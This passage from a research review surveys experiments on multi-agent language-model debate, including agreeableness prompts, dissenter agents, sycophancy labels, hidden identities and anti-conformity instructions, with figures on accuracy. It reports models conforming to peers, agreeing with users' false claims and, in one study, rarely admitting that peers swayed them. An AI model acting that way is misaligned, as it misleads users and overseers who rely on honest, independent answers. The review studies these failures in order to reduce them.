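Changing the judge's personality made little difference to accuracy on CommonsenseQA, which stayed around 86 to 87% whether the prompt demanded correct answers or told the judge to please the debaters. This may be because the judge had to choose one of the debaters' answers, so it had no alternative when they agreed and couldn't please both when they disagreed. A reviewer facing a single confident author doesn't have these constraints, so the wording of its prompt may still matter.

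### Do the two studies conflict?

Smit and colleagues got better results from a devil agent that agreed 90% of the time, while Yao and colleagues got their worst results from agents that tried hard to agree. Differences between the prompts explain most of this conflict. At the low end of Smit's scale, an agent has to disagree even when it thinks its peer is right, so raising agreement removes forced opposition. An agent at the low end of Yao's scale only has to put accuracy first, and raising agreement replaces that commitment with a duty to please. Forced opposition and a duty to please both make agents ignore the merits of an answer, so accuracy can rise with agreement on Smit's scale and fall with it on Yao's.

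The results for Society of Minds are harder to reconcile. Smit and colleagues improved this design, which has no devil, by about 5% by adjusting how readily its agents agreed, while Yao and colleagues gained almost nothing from their Qwen pairs in the same design. The models and questions differed, and telling an agent to agree 90% of the time is different from allowing it to sacrifice the facts. Running both sets of prompts on the same models would show which of these differences matters. Until then, the safest reading is that designers should avoid forcing agents either to oppose or to agree, and shouldn't expect much from fine adjustments in between.

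### Which agent should hold firm

A more recent experiment used agents that differed much more in ability. In *When Order Matters*, Xu, Hooi and Qiao (2026) put two copies of a weaker model in a debate with one stronger model. The agents spoke in turn for four rounds, with the strong agent last, and the majority of final answers decided the result. The researchers used ten model pairings and four sets of difficult multiple-choice questions.

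They prompted either the strong agent or both weak agents to have high or low agreeableness, and left the other side's prompt unchanged. They also measured the strong agent's influence, which is the share of debates that ended on its answer. This share includes only debates where the strong and weak models had given different answers when working alone and the debate ended on one of those two answers. The table gives the changes in percentage points compared with no personality prompts.

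| Side given the prompt | Agreeableness | Strong agent's influence | Final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong agent | Low | +9.6 | +1.6 |
| Strong agent | High | −11.1 | −5.1 |
| Weak agents | Low | −4.8 | −2.4 |
| Weak agents | High | +3.8 | 0.0 |

The same instruction to resist other views helped when the strong agent received it and hurt when the weak agents did. If every agent were told to hold firm, these effects might partly cancel out, though Xu and colleagues did not test that combination. When they made the strong agent less agreeable and the weak agents more agreeable at the same time, the strong agent's influence rose further, from 68% to 71%, but accuracy fell from 68.1% to 67.2%. Too much deference seems to have suppressed the weak agents' occasional useful contributions.

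Letting the strong agent speak first, with no personality prompts, gave 68.8% accuracy. This is slightly better than the best personality setting and doesn't require deciding how stubborn an agent should be.

### Where each view appears

The strong agent's answer prevailed in 80% of the disputed debates when it spoke first and 59% when it spoke last. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026), however, found an advantage for views that came last in *Key Decision-Makers in Multi-Agent Debates*. In their main experiment, ten agents answered independently, then read one another's answers as a list and updated their own. The researchers used the answer key to put correct answers at the end of the list, an arrangement they call "Truth Last".

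This raised the accuracy of Qwen2.5-3B, a small model, on logic puzzles from 41% to 64%. GPT-4o mini, which had less room to improve, rose from 87% to 90%. Placing wrong answers late strengthened them too. In a separate test, Zhang and colleagues added opposing answers to the end of a list of 40 answers on one side. About 20 opposing answers were enough to shift the result by half.

The two findings are compatible because the agents formed their first answers differently. In Xu's debates, every agent except the first speaker read another agent's answer before giving its own, so an early mistake could influence the whole discussion. Zhang's agents all committed to an answer before reading the list, and the last item was the most recent thing they had read. Collecting independent reviews first should therefore remove most of the first speaker's advantage, but the order in which the system presents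 those reviews can still sway the agents.

Nobody knows the correct answer in a real review, so Zhang and colleagues also tested a version that puts the most widely shared answer last. The gains were much smaller. Qwen2.5-3B rose from 41% to 50% on the logic puzzles, below the 54% it reached by voting without debate, and GPT-4o mini rose from 87% to 89%.

This version has a serious drawback for a review system because it puts the majority's views last, where they are most persuasive. If one reviewer had found the missing page of orders and several others had approved the code, the approvals would come last. A random order avoids favouring either side, and in Zhang's tests it was about as accurate as a fixed order.

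### Contentious first, cooperative later

Instead of keeping the same level of opposition throughout, Chang and Chang (2025), in *Multi-Agent Collaborative Intelligence*, start with a high level and lower it when the debate stops making progress. If $C_t$ is the level of contentiousness in round $t$, the next level is

$$C_{t+1} = \max\big(0,\ C_t - \alpha_I\,\pi_I - \alpha_D\,\pi_D\big)$$

Here $\pi_I$ is 1 if recent rounds have stopped reducing the agents' uncertainty and 0 otherwise, and $\pi_D$ does the same for their disagreement. The two $\alpha$ values set how far the level drops. In a typical debate, the level drops from 0.9, where the prompt tells agents to challenge each other aggressively, to 0.5, where it tells them to build on points of agreement, and sometimes on to 0.3. Meanwhile, a moderator scores each argument and the evidence it cites, and admits only arguments that meet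 thresholds that rise during the debate.

Chang and Chang tested this on 1,500 medical cases, in which pairs of models from 2024 had to name a disease from a list of symptoms. The full system was right 77.8% of the time. Accuracy fell to 73.9% when they kept contentiousness high throughout, the same as a majority vote among 20 answers. When they kept it low, accuracy fell to 71.8%, slightly below the 72.1% of the best single model.

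When the researchers kept the schedule but removed the threshold for evidence quality, however, accuracy fell to 72.6%, barely above the best single model. They also tuned the schedule on separate development data, so a new task might need different settings.

Agreement at the end of such a debate can be weak evidence for the answer. In one case, GPT-4o first favoured dengue fever, while Gemini would only diagnose a viral infection. Over three rounds, their disagreement score, on a scale from 0 to 1, fell from 0.56 to 0.37 and then to 0.02, and both settled on dengue, which was correct. But by the third round they were being prompted to build on agreement, so the final drop adds little support for the diagnosis. An agent may also sound more agreeable without changing its position, and *What Does Multi-Agent Debate Actually Change?* (2026) measures changes of position separately for each turn.

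*Multi-Agent Debate for Explainable Trading* (2026) found little benefit from adjusting agreeableness during a debate. Four agents proposed investment portfolios, and an automatic controller changed the agents' prompts between rounds when the portfolios became too similar. Most of the convergence happened at the first revision, before the controller could respond. The agents first wanted to hold 10% to 50% of the money in cash, but after five rounds they all wanted 55% to 61%, which was more than a compromise because it was above every starting position. Strong instructions against converging didn't prevent it either. There is no correct portfolio to compare the results with, so the convergence wasn't necessarily a mistake, but its timing supports Chang and Chang's decision to begin with strong opposition.

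Longer debates rarely undo an early consensus. In *Who Convinced Whom?* (2026), groups of three agents debated for twelve rounds. By the end, 94 to 99% of the groups that started divided were unanimous, compared with about 36% when the agents reconsidered their answers alone. The groups usually settled on the answer that two of the three already held, including when it was wrong, and few agents changed their answers in the late rounds.

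This makes the cooperative phase risky for a lone reviewer who has found a real bug. A system can soften the tone of later rounds, but the reviewer should need as much evidence to withdraw an objection in the last round as in the first.

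## Experiments that add a dissenter or label unreliable peers

A designer can add an agent whose job is to disagree, or change what the existing agents know about one another, instead of making them more or less agreeable.

### A dissenter for medical cases

Wang, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *Silence is Not Consensus*, studied teams of agents that answer medical exam questions. Each agent proposes a diagnosis, reads the others' proposals and may then comment, but often none does. Wang and colleagues call this "silent agreement". Their remedy is the Catfish Agent, named after the story that a catfish in a tank of sardines keeps the sardines moving.

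A Moderator agent first sorts each case by difficulty, which determines how much freedom the dissenter has:

- In a basic case, the Moderator answers alone. The Catfish Agent reads its reasoning and comments only if it finds a gap. The Moderator then makes the final decision.
- In an intermediate case, the Moderator recruits several specialists and assigns the Catfish Agent a specialty too. The other agents write independent diagnoses before the discussion starts. The Catfish Agent then reads every turn, looking for contradictions, overlooked diagnoses and weak support. The discussion ends at a round limit, or when the team agrees and two challenges in a row have failed to produce real disagreement.
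- In an advanced case, several teams work in sequence and pass on their reports. The Catfish Agent moves between teams and chooses its own medical identity, and the members have to answer its challenges.

The Catfish Agent also adjusts its tone. If the agents are starting to converge on thin evidence, it asks a mild question inviting them to look further. If they have reached a conclusion without solid support, it asks pointed questions about their assumptions. If they have agreed quickly and uncritically, it challenges their reasoning outright. The Catfish Agent is a language model that reads the discussion and judges whether to step in, without a fixed rule for detecting these situations, so a persuasive wrong argument could keep it quiet too.

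One advanced case concerned a woman with diabetes, kidney disease and high blood pressure. The first team wanted to replace one of her drugs with another that protects the kidneys. The Catfish Agent, posing as a kidney specialist, objected that this would not lower her blood pressure enough and proposed adding amlodipine. The team switched to that answer. A second team went back to the original plan, but the Moderator finally chose amlodipine, the correct answer.

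The first team's reply referred to "nephrology's concerns", so its members seem to have treated the dissenter as a colleague with a real opinion. That might help, since sincere dissent works better than role-played dissent in human groups, but a specialist's title would also make a mistaken objection more persuasive.

### How much the Catfish Agent helped

Wang and colleagues tested the system on nine sets of hard medical questions. Averaged over the sets, GPT-4o scored 18% alone and 33% in teams with a Catfish Agent. MDAgents, an earlier team design without a dissenter, scored 16%, and AFlow, which searches automatically for a good arrangement of agents, scored 29%.

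The headline result, a 12.7-point lead over DeepSeek-R1, compares a team running on o3-mini with a single answer from another model. It includes no o3-mini team without a Catfish Agent, so it can't separate the benefit of dissent from that of having a team.

A test on one of the sets, MedQA, isolates the dissenter better. All the agents ran on GPT-4o.

| Where the Catfish Agent acts | Accuracy | Intermediate cases with no discussion |
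|---|---|---|
| Nowhere | 36% | 21 of 34 |
| With the Moderator only | 39% | 17 of 33 |
| In the team only | 44% | 10 of 30 |
| Both, neutral tone | 45% | 10 of 43 |
| Both, adjusted tone | 50% | 6 of 35 |

The Catfish Agent helped more inside the team than beside the Moderator. Adjusting its tone added five correct answers per hundred questions, which could be due to chance. The drop in silence mostly confirms that the Catfish Agent got the other agents talking, as it was designed to do.

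Silence was also a weaker sign of error than Wang and colleagues suggest. MDAgents answered 61% of all MedQA questions without discussion, and 68% of the ones it got wrong. For MedAgents, another team design, the figures were 64% and 62%, so answers given without discussion were wrong slightly less often than the rest. The researchers report a statistically significant link between silence and error for both systems, which is hard to reconcile with these percentages.

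The benchmark's hard sets consist partly of questions that models tend to get wrong, so the choice of questions favoured dissent, as it did in Liang and colleagues' translation test. The results don't show how many correct answers a Catfish Agent would overturn on ordinary questions. On questions about medical images, where the sets were less selective, the system beat the best rival by only one to three questions out of 50.

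### Rewriting the question when agents copy

Pitre, Ramakrishnan and Wang (2025), in *CONSENSAGENT*, used measurable signs of trouble instead of a dissenter's judgement. Their system, ConsensAgent, interrupts a debate when it detects one of the following:

- Most agents repeat their previous answers without reaching agreement.
- Most agents swap answers with one another.
- Agents adopt a peer's answer and give an explanation that scores above 80% on a standard measure of text similarity.

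The first sign appeared in 3 to 7% of debates and the other two in 15 to 40%. But similar explanations are weak evidence of copying, because two agents that solve an arithmetic problem correctly will often write the same steps.

After interrupting, ConsensAgent has a specially trained version of GPT-4o rewrite the question instead of raising an objection, and the agents debate the new version. To train this rewriter, Pitre and colleagues gave GPT-4o 150 questions from each dataset, along with the correct answers and transcripts of agents debating them. GPT-4o listed three problems with each question and wrote three new versions. The researchers tried each version nine times, kept the most successful one, and trained the rewriter on the 100 best examples. In use, the rewriter sees only the original question.

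The table compares ConsensAgent's accuracy with that of ReConcile, an earlier debate system that uses different models, and its number of rounds with that of ordinary debate. The agents ran on Llama 3, Mistral and GPT-4o, with 100 questions per set. ConsensAgent's total includes the rounds both before and after the interruption.

| Questions | ReConcile accuracy | ConsensAgent accuracy | Rounds in ordinary debate | Rounds with ConsensAgent |
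|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kitab (lists of books) | 66% | 80% | 3.8 | 3.5 |
| CLUTRR (family relations) | 49% | 62% | 3.4 | 3.6 |
| HotpotQA (linked facts) | 56% | 60% | 2.6 | 3.1 |
| Ethics | 72% | 78% | 2.1 | 2.6 |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 93% | 96% | 2.4 | 2.8 |
| TriviaQA | 65% | 77% | 2.5 | 3.0 |

Accuracy rose on all six sets, but the number of rounds also rose on five of them. Once agents had the new question, they usually agreed within one or two rounds. ConsensAgent didn't beat every alternative. On HotpotQA, GPT-4o reached 64% without any debate by refining its own answers and taking a vote.

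Less copying probably doesn't explain most of the gain, because some of the rewritten questions contain part of the solution. One CLUTRR question tells a story and asks how Johanna and Henry are related. The rewritten version starts by stating that Wayne is Johanna's husband and Henry is Wayne's father, which leaves a single step. A rewritten arithmetic question lists all the calculations in order. Without the rewriter, the group's average accuracy fell from 76% to 60%, and asking a model to make the question clearer worked much less well than using the trained rewriter. *The Cost of Consensus* includes ConsensAgent among the studies that don't control for prompt structure.

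### A permanent dissenter or one on call

The Catfish Agent speaks only when it detects a problem. Wang and colleagues did not compare it with a dissenter that objects in every case, and none of the other experiments here makes that comparison. Pitre and colleagues suggest that users could rewrite every question at the start instead of waiting for signs of a problem in the debate. Their rewriter never reads the debate, so waiting doesn't improve the new question and only avoids rewriting questions whose debates show no such signs.

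A simple calculation shows when a dissenter on call should do better than a permanent one. Suppose that a share $A$ of a group's verdicts would be right without dissent. A dissenter who speaks corrects a wrong verdict with probability $v$ and overturns a right one with probability $u$. If it always speaks, accuracy changes by

$$\Delta_{\text{always}} = (1-A)\,v - A\,u$$

If a trigger calls in the dissenter for a share $t_w$ of the wrong verdicts and a share $t_r$ of the right ones, the change is

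$$\Delta_{\text{on call}} = t_w\,(1-A)\,v - t_r\,A\,u$$

The table uses illustrative values: the dissenter corrects 40% of the wrong verdicts it challenges and overturns 10% of the right ones, and the trigger flags 70% of the wrong verdicts and 30% of the right ones.

| Right without dissent | Permanent dissenter | Dissenter on call |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 0 points | +3.2 points |
| 30% | +25 points | +18.7 points |

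A permanent dissenter helps more on hard questions, where most verdicts are wrong and a dissenter that speaks only when triggered misses some of the errors. On easier questions, the trigger prevents needless attacks on correct verdicts. This fits the finding by Smit and colleagues that a devil agent ordered to disagree did badly on ordinary medical exam questions. It also suggests that a permanent dissenter might have beaten the Catfish Agent on the hard sets.

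The calculation depends on an informative trigger. If the trigger fires equally often on right and wrong verdicts, so that $t_w = t_r = t$, the dissenter on call has exactly $t$ times the effect of a permanent one. In the medical teams, silence occurred almost equally often with right and wrong verdicts.

A code review can use a more specific trigger. In the page-count example, a script could add a dissenter whenever a reviewer withdraws a finding without quoting code or test output. The script would then add one for the mistaken withdrawal but not for the justified one.

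Some disagreement may also be worth keeping permanently. Wu and Ito argue in *The Hidden Strength of Disagreement* that agents which share information but decide separately can adapt better when conditions change. That benefit matters less in a review, which has to end in a single verdict on a fixed piece of work.

### When one peer breaks ranks

Weng, Chen and Wang (2025), in *Do as We Do, Not as You Think*, tested how a model responds to dissent among its peers. The model answered reasoning questions after seeing scripted answers from six peers. It was also shown several earlier rounds, which gave the peers a track record. In the "trust" test, the peers were right in the earlier rounds and wrong in the last. The "doubt" test reversed this order.

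Llama3-70B generally abandoned fewer correct answers as the majority shrank. But Qwen2-72B abandoned its correct answers more often, in about 40% of cases instead of 30%, when one of the six peers in the trust test disagreed with the rest and gave the correct answer. That peer had given wrong answers in the earlier rounds, so its agreement may have made Qwen2-72B less likely to keep the correct answer. A dissenter with a history of false alarms might have the same effect in a review.

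Weng and colleagues used models from 2024 and earlier, but newer models don't necessarily follow majorities less. In simulations from *Drivers of LLM Consensus Formation Under Competing Incentives* (2026), ChatGPT 5.6-sol stood out for strict majority-following and low stubbornness. Following the majority is a sensible way to reach a consensus, though, so the model might behave differently when it has a correct answer to defend.

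### Telling agents which peers are sycophantic

Instead of leaving agents to infer their peers' reliability from a few rounds, a designer can measure it in advance. Kasprova, Parulekar and colleagues (2026), in *Too Polite to Disagree*, did this with six open models from the Llama and Qwen families, ranging from 3 billion to 32 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model). The experiment had four steps:

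1. The researchers asked each model multiple-choice questions, then had a user endorse a wrong option. They scored how readily the model called the user correct, including when it had given a different answer itself.
2. They turned the scores into labels, from "least sycophantic" to "very sycophantic".
3. On new questions, a user again endorsed a wrong option, and each model independently replied "correct" or "incorrect".
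4. In later rounds, each model saw its peers' latest one-word replies with their labels, and could change its own.

Accuracy tended to fall during the discussion without labels but rose with them. The final majority was right 10.5 percentage points more often with labels. The smallest Llama model gained 22 points. On 15 other subjects, the same labels raised majority accuracy by 14 points. Updating the labels during the discussion worked no better than keeping them fixed.

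To test whether the ranking itself mattered, Kasprova and colleagues also tried random labels and labels based on each model's accuracy. Neither did as well overall as the sycophancy labels. Both had mixed effects on accuracy, and some models did worse on some subjects than with no labels. Random labels still reduced sycophancy somewhat, which suggests that part of the benefit came from merely mentioning sycophancy.

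This is hard to rule out because the user was always wrong in the experiment. The right reply was always "incorrect", so anything that made the models more contrary would have raised accuracy. The experiment also can't show how many correct claims the labels would lead agents to reject. Similarly, if a code review test used only faulty code, a reviewer that rejected everything would get a perfect score.

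The experiment also measures agreement with a user's false claim, not deference to other agents, and a model that resists users isn't necessarily accurate. With the labels, the 3-billion-parameter Qwen model accounted for 25% of the largest Qwen model's answer changes, up from 19%, even though it was one of the two smallest models in the group. Because peers sent only one word, the models had only the labels for weighing one reply against another, whereas a reviewer that can read an argument and run the code has better evidence.

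Labels can also become inaccurate when conditions change. *Directional Influence and Consensus Formation in Multi-Agent Systems* reports that one model defers to another only under certain conditions, rather than according to a fixed ranking. A label based on exam questions may therefore be wrong for code.

### When distrust backfires

In the doubt test by Weng and colleagues, agents learned to distrust their peers, who then gave the correct answer in the last round. The five main models abandoned an average of 47% of the answers they had got right alone, which is worse than the 31% in the trust test, where the peers were wrong. The models apparently rejected their own correct answers because unreliable peers agreed with them. Labelling a peer as "very sycophantic" could have a similar effect when that peer is right.

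A general warning carries the same risk. The debate prompt in *Free-MAD* (2025) tells every agent that some of the others may be malicious and deliberately spreading wrong answers, and it forbids adopting an answer because most agents hold it. The rest of the prompt is more careful, requiring each agent to identify the exact type of error in a peer's reasoning and check whether it made the same mistake. But an agent that can't tell whether the others are right has to keep its own answer, which would block some good corrections as well as bad ones.

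Weng and colleagues also tried two remedies that don't mention particular peers. One replaced the "helpful assistant" prompt with a persona that thinks independently. They measured independence as the share of initially correct answers that a model kept in both the trust and doubt tests. This share rose from 29% to 40% for Llama3-70B and from 58% to 69% for Qwen2-72B. But both models also became less likely to adopt a correct answer from their peers, so the persona did not clearly make them resist only wrong answers.

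The other remedy was to ask the model to double-check its answer. This raised Llama3-70B's independence to 69%, a much larger gain than the persona produced. But in the trust test, double-checking increased the share of correct answers that Qwen2-72B gave up from 31% to 45%, often by leading it to side with the majority. Designers who add a double-checking step should therefore test it on the model they plan to use, and preferably require the agent to check something outside the discussion, such as a test result.

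Asking agents whether they gave in to pressure would not have reliably revealed the problem. When Weng and colleagues asked models about answers they had changed to match their peers', Llama3-70B's replies acknowledged the influence in 63% of cases and Qwen2-72B's in only 3%.

### Hiding who said what

Debate prompts normally tell an agent which answer is its own and which came from a peer. Rather than add labels with more information about peers, Choi, Zhu and Li (2025) removed these markers in *When Identity Skews Debate*, so the agent saw the same answers without knowing who had written them.

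They explain the effect by extending the tally model from their theorem on debate and voting. In the new version, an agent adds $w_{\text{own}}$ points for its own previous answer and $w_{\text{peer}}$ points for a peer's. Suppose the two disagree, and the agent's tally before the update holds $a_{\text{own}}$ and $a_{\text{peer}}$ points for the two answers. If $S$ is the total after the update, the chance of giving the peer's answer minus the chance of keeping its own is

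$$\frac{(a_{\text{peer}} - a_{\text{own}}) + (w_{\text{peer}} - w_{\text{own}})}{S}$$

The first bracket reflects what the agent believed, and the second reflects who gave each answer. Suppose an agent starts with three points for its own answer and two for its peer's. If it adds one point to its own and three to the peer's, the tally becomes four to five, and it now favours the answer it had thought less likely. Without the markers, it has no basis for unequal weights, so it adds one point to each and still favours its own answer, four to three.

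Choi and colleagues tested this with five open models on four sets of questions. Each debate had five copies of one model, and each copy saw one peer's answer. In 18 of the 20 combinations of model and question set, the markers biased the models towards their peers' answers. On medical questions, Qwen2.5-32B switched to the peer's answer in 80% of disagreements and kept its own in 19%. Without the markers, it switched in 51% and kept its own in 49%. On school mathematics, Mistral-7B was biased towards its own answers, and removing the markers reduced that bias.

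Hiding identities also tended to reduce harmful adoption more than beneficial adoption, which matters because an even split is not a benefit in itself. For Qwen2.5-32B on the medical questions, harmful adoption fell by 64% and beneficial adoption by only 15%. Most other combinations showed the same pattern, though not always as strongly. If half the agents start out right, and discussion with visible identities makes 20% of the correct agents wrong and 30% of the incorrect agents right, reductions of 64% and 15% would raise accuracy after discussion by about 4 points.

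Hiding identities conflicts with labelling peers, but a designer can partly combine the two. When all the agents are copies of one model, an agent can't judge an answer's quality by whether the answer is its own, so hiding that information does little harm. When the agents differ in ability, it can be worth telling them who is more reliable, provided that someone has measured reliability on similar work.

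For the page-count review, the system could give a fresh agent two unsigned claims with whatever evidence supports them. The claim that customers with 95 orders never see the last five would come with a test result, while the claim that other code handles the remainder would come with no evidence. The agent would have no earlier position to defend and couldn't defer to a claim's author, because it wouldn't know who that was.

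## Whether instructed disagreement changes answers, and for the better

Hao and colleagues measured how often agents change their answers with no peer present. In the same experiment, they also measured the added effect of peers and tested a prompt meant to reduce conformity.

### Asking again, with and without peers

Five copies of GPT-4o separately answered 4,900 questions from MMLU-Pro. They disagreed on about a fifth, and the main experiment used 1,040 of these, giving 5,200 cases, one for each copy on each question. Each copy then reconsidered its first answer in three separate calls, once alone, once with its peers' answers, and once with both their answers and their reasoning.

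The copies changed 37% of their answers when working alone, 47% after seeing their peers' answers and 51% after seeing the reasoning too. Peers' answers affected more cases than the 10-point difference between the first two figures suggests, because they led copies to change some answers and keep others. In 1,094 cases the copy changed its answer only when it could see its peers' answers, and in 581 it did so only when it was alone.

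To isolate the first effect, Hao and colleagues looked at the 3,277 cases in which the copy kept its answer when alone. In 960 of them (29.3%), the copy adopted a peer's answer after seeing the peers' choices. Of these changes, 295 were harmful, 349 were beneficial and 316 went from one wrong answer to another. The test alone was repeated only once, and a copy that kept its answer then might have changed it on a second try, so the 29.3% probably still includes some changes unrelated to the peers.

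Even without peers, the wording of the request affects how often a model changes its answer. In a side test on 198 difficult science questions, GPT-4o changed 8.8% of its answers when asked to answer again and 16.7% when asked to reconsider. A designer who writes "reconsider" into a debate prompt is therefore encouraging change before any peer has responded.

### Putting the counts into the formula

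Of the 3,277 stable copies, 1,466 had started out right and 1,811 wrong. This gives measured values for the share that start right, the rate of harmful adoption and the rate of beneficial adoption:

$$p = \frac{1466}{3277} \approx 0.447 \qquad h = \frac{295}{1466} \approx 0.201 \qquad b = \frac{349}{1811} \approx 0.193$$

Accuracy after seeing the peers' answers is then

$$A = p - ph + (1-p)b \approx 0.447 - 0.090 + 0.106 \approx 0.464$$

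Peers' answers therefore raised accuracy by about 1.6 points, or 54 answers. (The calculation ignores the few copies that switched to an answer no peer had given.) An instruction that blocked half of all adoptions would halve that gain. To improve accuracy, an instruction has to prevent harmful adoption at least 349/295, or 1.18, times as strongly as beneficial adoption, so even a slightly selective instruction would have helped these agents.

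Two other models came even closer to balance on the same 4,900 questions.

| Model | Questions with disagreement used | Harmful | Beneficial | Wrong to wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 1,040 | 295 | 349 | 316 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 141 | 39 | 40 | 57 |
| Qwen3-Plus | 337 | 37 | 39 | 93 |

Choi and colleagues' theorem predicts equal gains and losses for copies of one model, so making every copy equally stubborn would not improve the results. An instruction about how to handle disagreement would also rarely apply to five copies of DeepSeek-V4-Flash, which disagreed on only 3% of the questions, and it would not help when all five agreed on a wrong answer.

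Copies that started out wrong rarely adopted a correct answer, partly because half of them had no correct peer to learn from. When at least one peer was right, 38% adopted the correct answer. Hao and colleagues also varied the number of correct peers directly, using the answer key to construct four peer answers for each of 250 copies that had started out wrong. With no correct peer, 6% of the copies ended up right, compared with 14% with one, 61% with two and 89% with three.

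A lone dissenter who states only a verdict therefore persuades few others and is also the most likely to give in. When none of the four peers shared a correct copy's answer, the copy switched to a wrong one in 68% of cases. When it could also read the peers' reasoning, it switched in 96%, though there were only 98 such cases. When three peers agreed with it, it switched in about 6% of cases, whether or not it could read their reasoning. The only reviewer to notice the missing page of orders is in the worst of these positions, because no peer agrees with it.

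### Individual gains that vanish in the vote

On the questions with disagreement, individual copies were right 42.2% of the time after reconsidering alone and 45.9% after reading their peers' reasoning. But over all 4,900 questions, a majority vote scored 77.35% in both conditions, because reading the reasoning corrected 107 wrong group verdicts and made 107 right ones wrong. The exchange also used 57% more tokens, the units of text that developers pay for.

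A vote on the first answers had scored 76.2%, so asking every copy to reconsider on its own improved the score as much as the full debate did. A designer who compares a debate only with the first answers would credit the discussion with a gain that came from the second attempt.

### Reasons that mislead

Many concession rules let an agent change its answer only for a reason, so it matters how well agents can tell good reasons from bad ones. Among the GPT-4o copies that had kept their answers both when asked to reconsider and when shown only their peers' answers, 487 changed them after seeing the reasoning. Of these, 166 went from right to wrong, 146 from wrong to right, and 175 from one wrong answer to another, so they ended up wrong more than twice as often as right.

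Hao and colleagues then tested bad reasons in isolation. They took 500 cases in which GPT-4o seemed easy to mislead and told the model that it had earlier given the correct answer, which was true in about half the cases. One invented peer supported a wrong answer in one of four ways. The table shows how often each model adopted the wrong answer.

| What the peer offered | GPT-4o | DeepSeek-V4-Flash | Qwen3-Plus |
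|---|---|---|---|
| The wrong answer alone | 64% | 20% | 23% |
| A claim that the answer is correct | 65% | 24% | 38% |
| Empty text in the style of an argument | 78% | 12% | 36% |
| A plausible but wrong argument | 87% | 37% | 54% |

These rates are far higher than an ordinary debate would produce because of how the researchers chose the cases, so the comparison between rows is more useful. Text that sounded like reasoning but never addressed the question made GPT-4o more likely to give in and DeepSeek-V4-Flash less likely. All three models gave in most often to a plausible wrong argument. A rule requiring "a reason" might therefore protect some models from text that only sounds like reasoning, but it wouldn't protect any of them from a plausible wrong argument.

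### One prompt, two results

In their prompt against conformity, Hao and colleagues told agents not to change their answer "merely because other agents selected a different option". An agent could switch only if it could identify a concrete reason why its first answer was wrong or incomplete and why the alternative was better.

In the first test, the researchers used the answer key to select the 1,466 stable copies that had started out right. They estimated which of these were most likely to give way and reran the 294 at greatest risk. The rule reduced the share that adopted a peer's wrong answer from 53% to 39% and raised accuracy from 42.5% to 57.1%. It made no significant difference to a random fifth of the copies or to the fifth at lowest risk.

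This result shows that the wording can change what agents do, but not whether it improves their judgment. Every copy in the test started with the correct answer, so agents told never to change their answers would have scored 100%.

For the second test, Hao and colleagues used only information that a working system would have, such as how many peers shared an agent's answer and how confident the agent was. They ranked all 5,200 cases by how likely the agent was to adopt a peer's answer and applied the rule to the top fifth, which is 1,040 cases. Compared with the same cases without the rule, there were:

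- 15 fewer harmful adoptions
- 22 fewer beneficial adoptions
- 57 fewer changes from one wrong answer to another
- 8 fewer correct answers overall

The loss of eight correct answers, or 0.8 points, could easily be due to chance. The margin of error runs from a loss of 3.5 points to a gain of 2.0, so the rule may have had a benefit too small for the test to detect. But most of the changes it prevented were harmless, and it blocked at least as many good changes as bad ones.

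Part of the difficulty was choosing which agents to instruct. The ranking was good at predicting which agents would change their answers. It placed an agent that adopted a peer's answer above one that didn't about 80% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. For harmful adoption in particular, a similar ranking was right only 66% of the time. Before the discussion, it is hard to tell agents that will be misled from those that will be corrected.

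The setup may also have made the rule less effective. The agents saw only their peers' answers, so an agent that needed a concrete reason to switch had to think of one itself. If the peers had attached a test result or a quotation from a source, the same rule might have better separated good changes from bad ones. Hao and colleagues didn't try this. They conclude that debate is easiest to justify where somebody can check the answers independently.

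### Paying agents to be right

A designer could also tell agents what to aim for and leave the method to them. Wynn and colleagues tried this with a system prompt that offered an imaginary payoff of one point for a correct answer and nothing for a wrong one, and told the agent to maximise its total. The idea comes from political science, where small payments for correct answers reduce the effect of partisanship on what people say about facts. They also dropped the phrase "additional advice" from the new debate prompt, which still asked for an updated answer.

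With either change, agents gave up correct answers about as often as before, and more often in many of the comparisons. Rewarding correct answers does not stop an agent from switching when it mistakes a peer's wrong argument for a good one, because switching then looks like the way to earn the point.

The agents were GPT-4o mini, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, all small models from 2024 or earlier. They debated in ten different groups of three, and each group answered samples of 100 questions from three sets. With the ordinary prompts, more answers changed from right to wrong than from wrong to right. The table compares a majority vote on the first answers with a majority vote after two rounds of debate.

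| Questions | Groups that lost accuracy | Largest loss | Largest gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| CommonsenseQA (everyday reasoning) | 10 of 10 | 8.0 points | None |
| MMLU (academic subjects) | 7 of 10 | 12.0 points | 5.6 points |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 4 of 10 | 6.8 points | 4.4 points |

Many of the smaller differences could be chance, but ten losses out of ten on the everyday questions are hard to explain that way. Including stronger agents didn't reliably prevent losses either. A group of two copies of GPT-4o mini and one of Mistral did slightly worse on all three sets after debating than by voting.

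Wynn and colleagues probably found losses while Hao and colleagues found small gains largely because the two teams counted different questions. Hao and colleagues kept only questions on which the copies disagreed, where just 37% of the first answers were right, so there was plenty to correct. Wynn and colleagues counted every question, and a group that starts out mostly right has more correct answers to lose. They also had no condition in which agents reconsidered alone, so some of the harmful switches might have happened without any peers. In both studies, an agent was most likely to abandon a correct answer when no other agent in the group shared it.

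### Hostile words and settled opinions

All of those agents ran on older or smaller models. In *What Does Multi-Agent Debate Actually Change?*, Chen Qian tested five newer models and used an instruction very close to an adversarial role prompt. The hostile version told an agent to "stress-test every position, including your own", to agree only if convinced after trying hard to refute the other side, and to treat premature consensus as a failure. The friendly version told it to look for common ground and concede readily when a point had merit. A neutral version added no instruction.

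The agents discussed 50 opinion questions from international surveys, in groups of two or three. Some groups consisted of three copies of GPT-5.6 Terra, some mixed three GPT-5.6 models, and some combined Terra with Qwen3.8-27B and Inkling, which come from other developers. Each agent first answered independently, then took turns replying to the others in a tone assigned anew for each turn. With each reply, it privately recorded how far it agreed with the message it was answering and its current answer to the original question.

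Qian took five measurements from these debates:

1. **What the agents reported.** Between 70.7% and 96.3% of replies under friendly instructions recorded strong agreement, depending on the group. Under hostile instructions, the range was 9.5% to 19.3%.
2. **What the replies expressed.** A model from outside the group read each reply without seeing the agent's label or the tone instruction. It chose the same level of agreement in 82% to 92% of cases, so the disagreement was visible in the text too.
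3. **Whether an agent's answer changed after a turn.** Agents switched to a different option in only 4% to 5% of turns.
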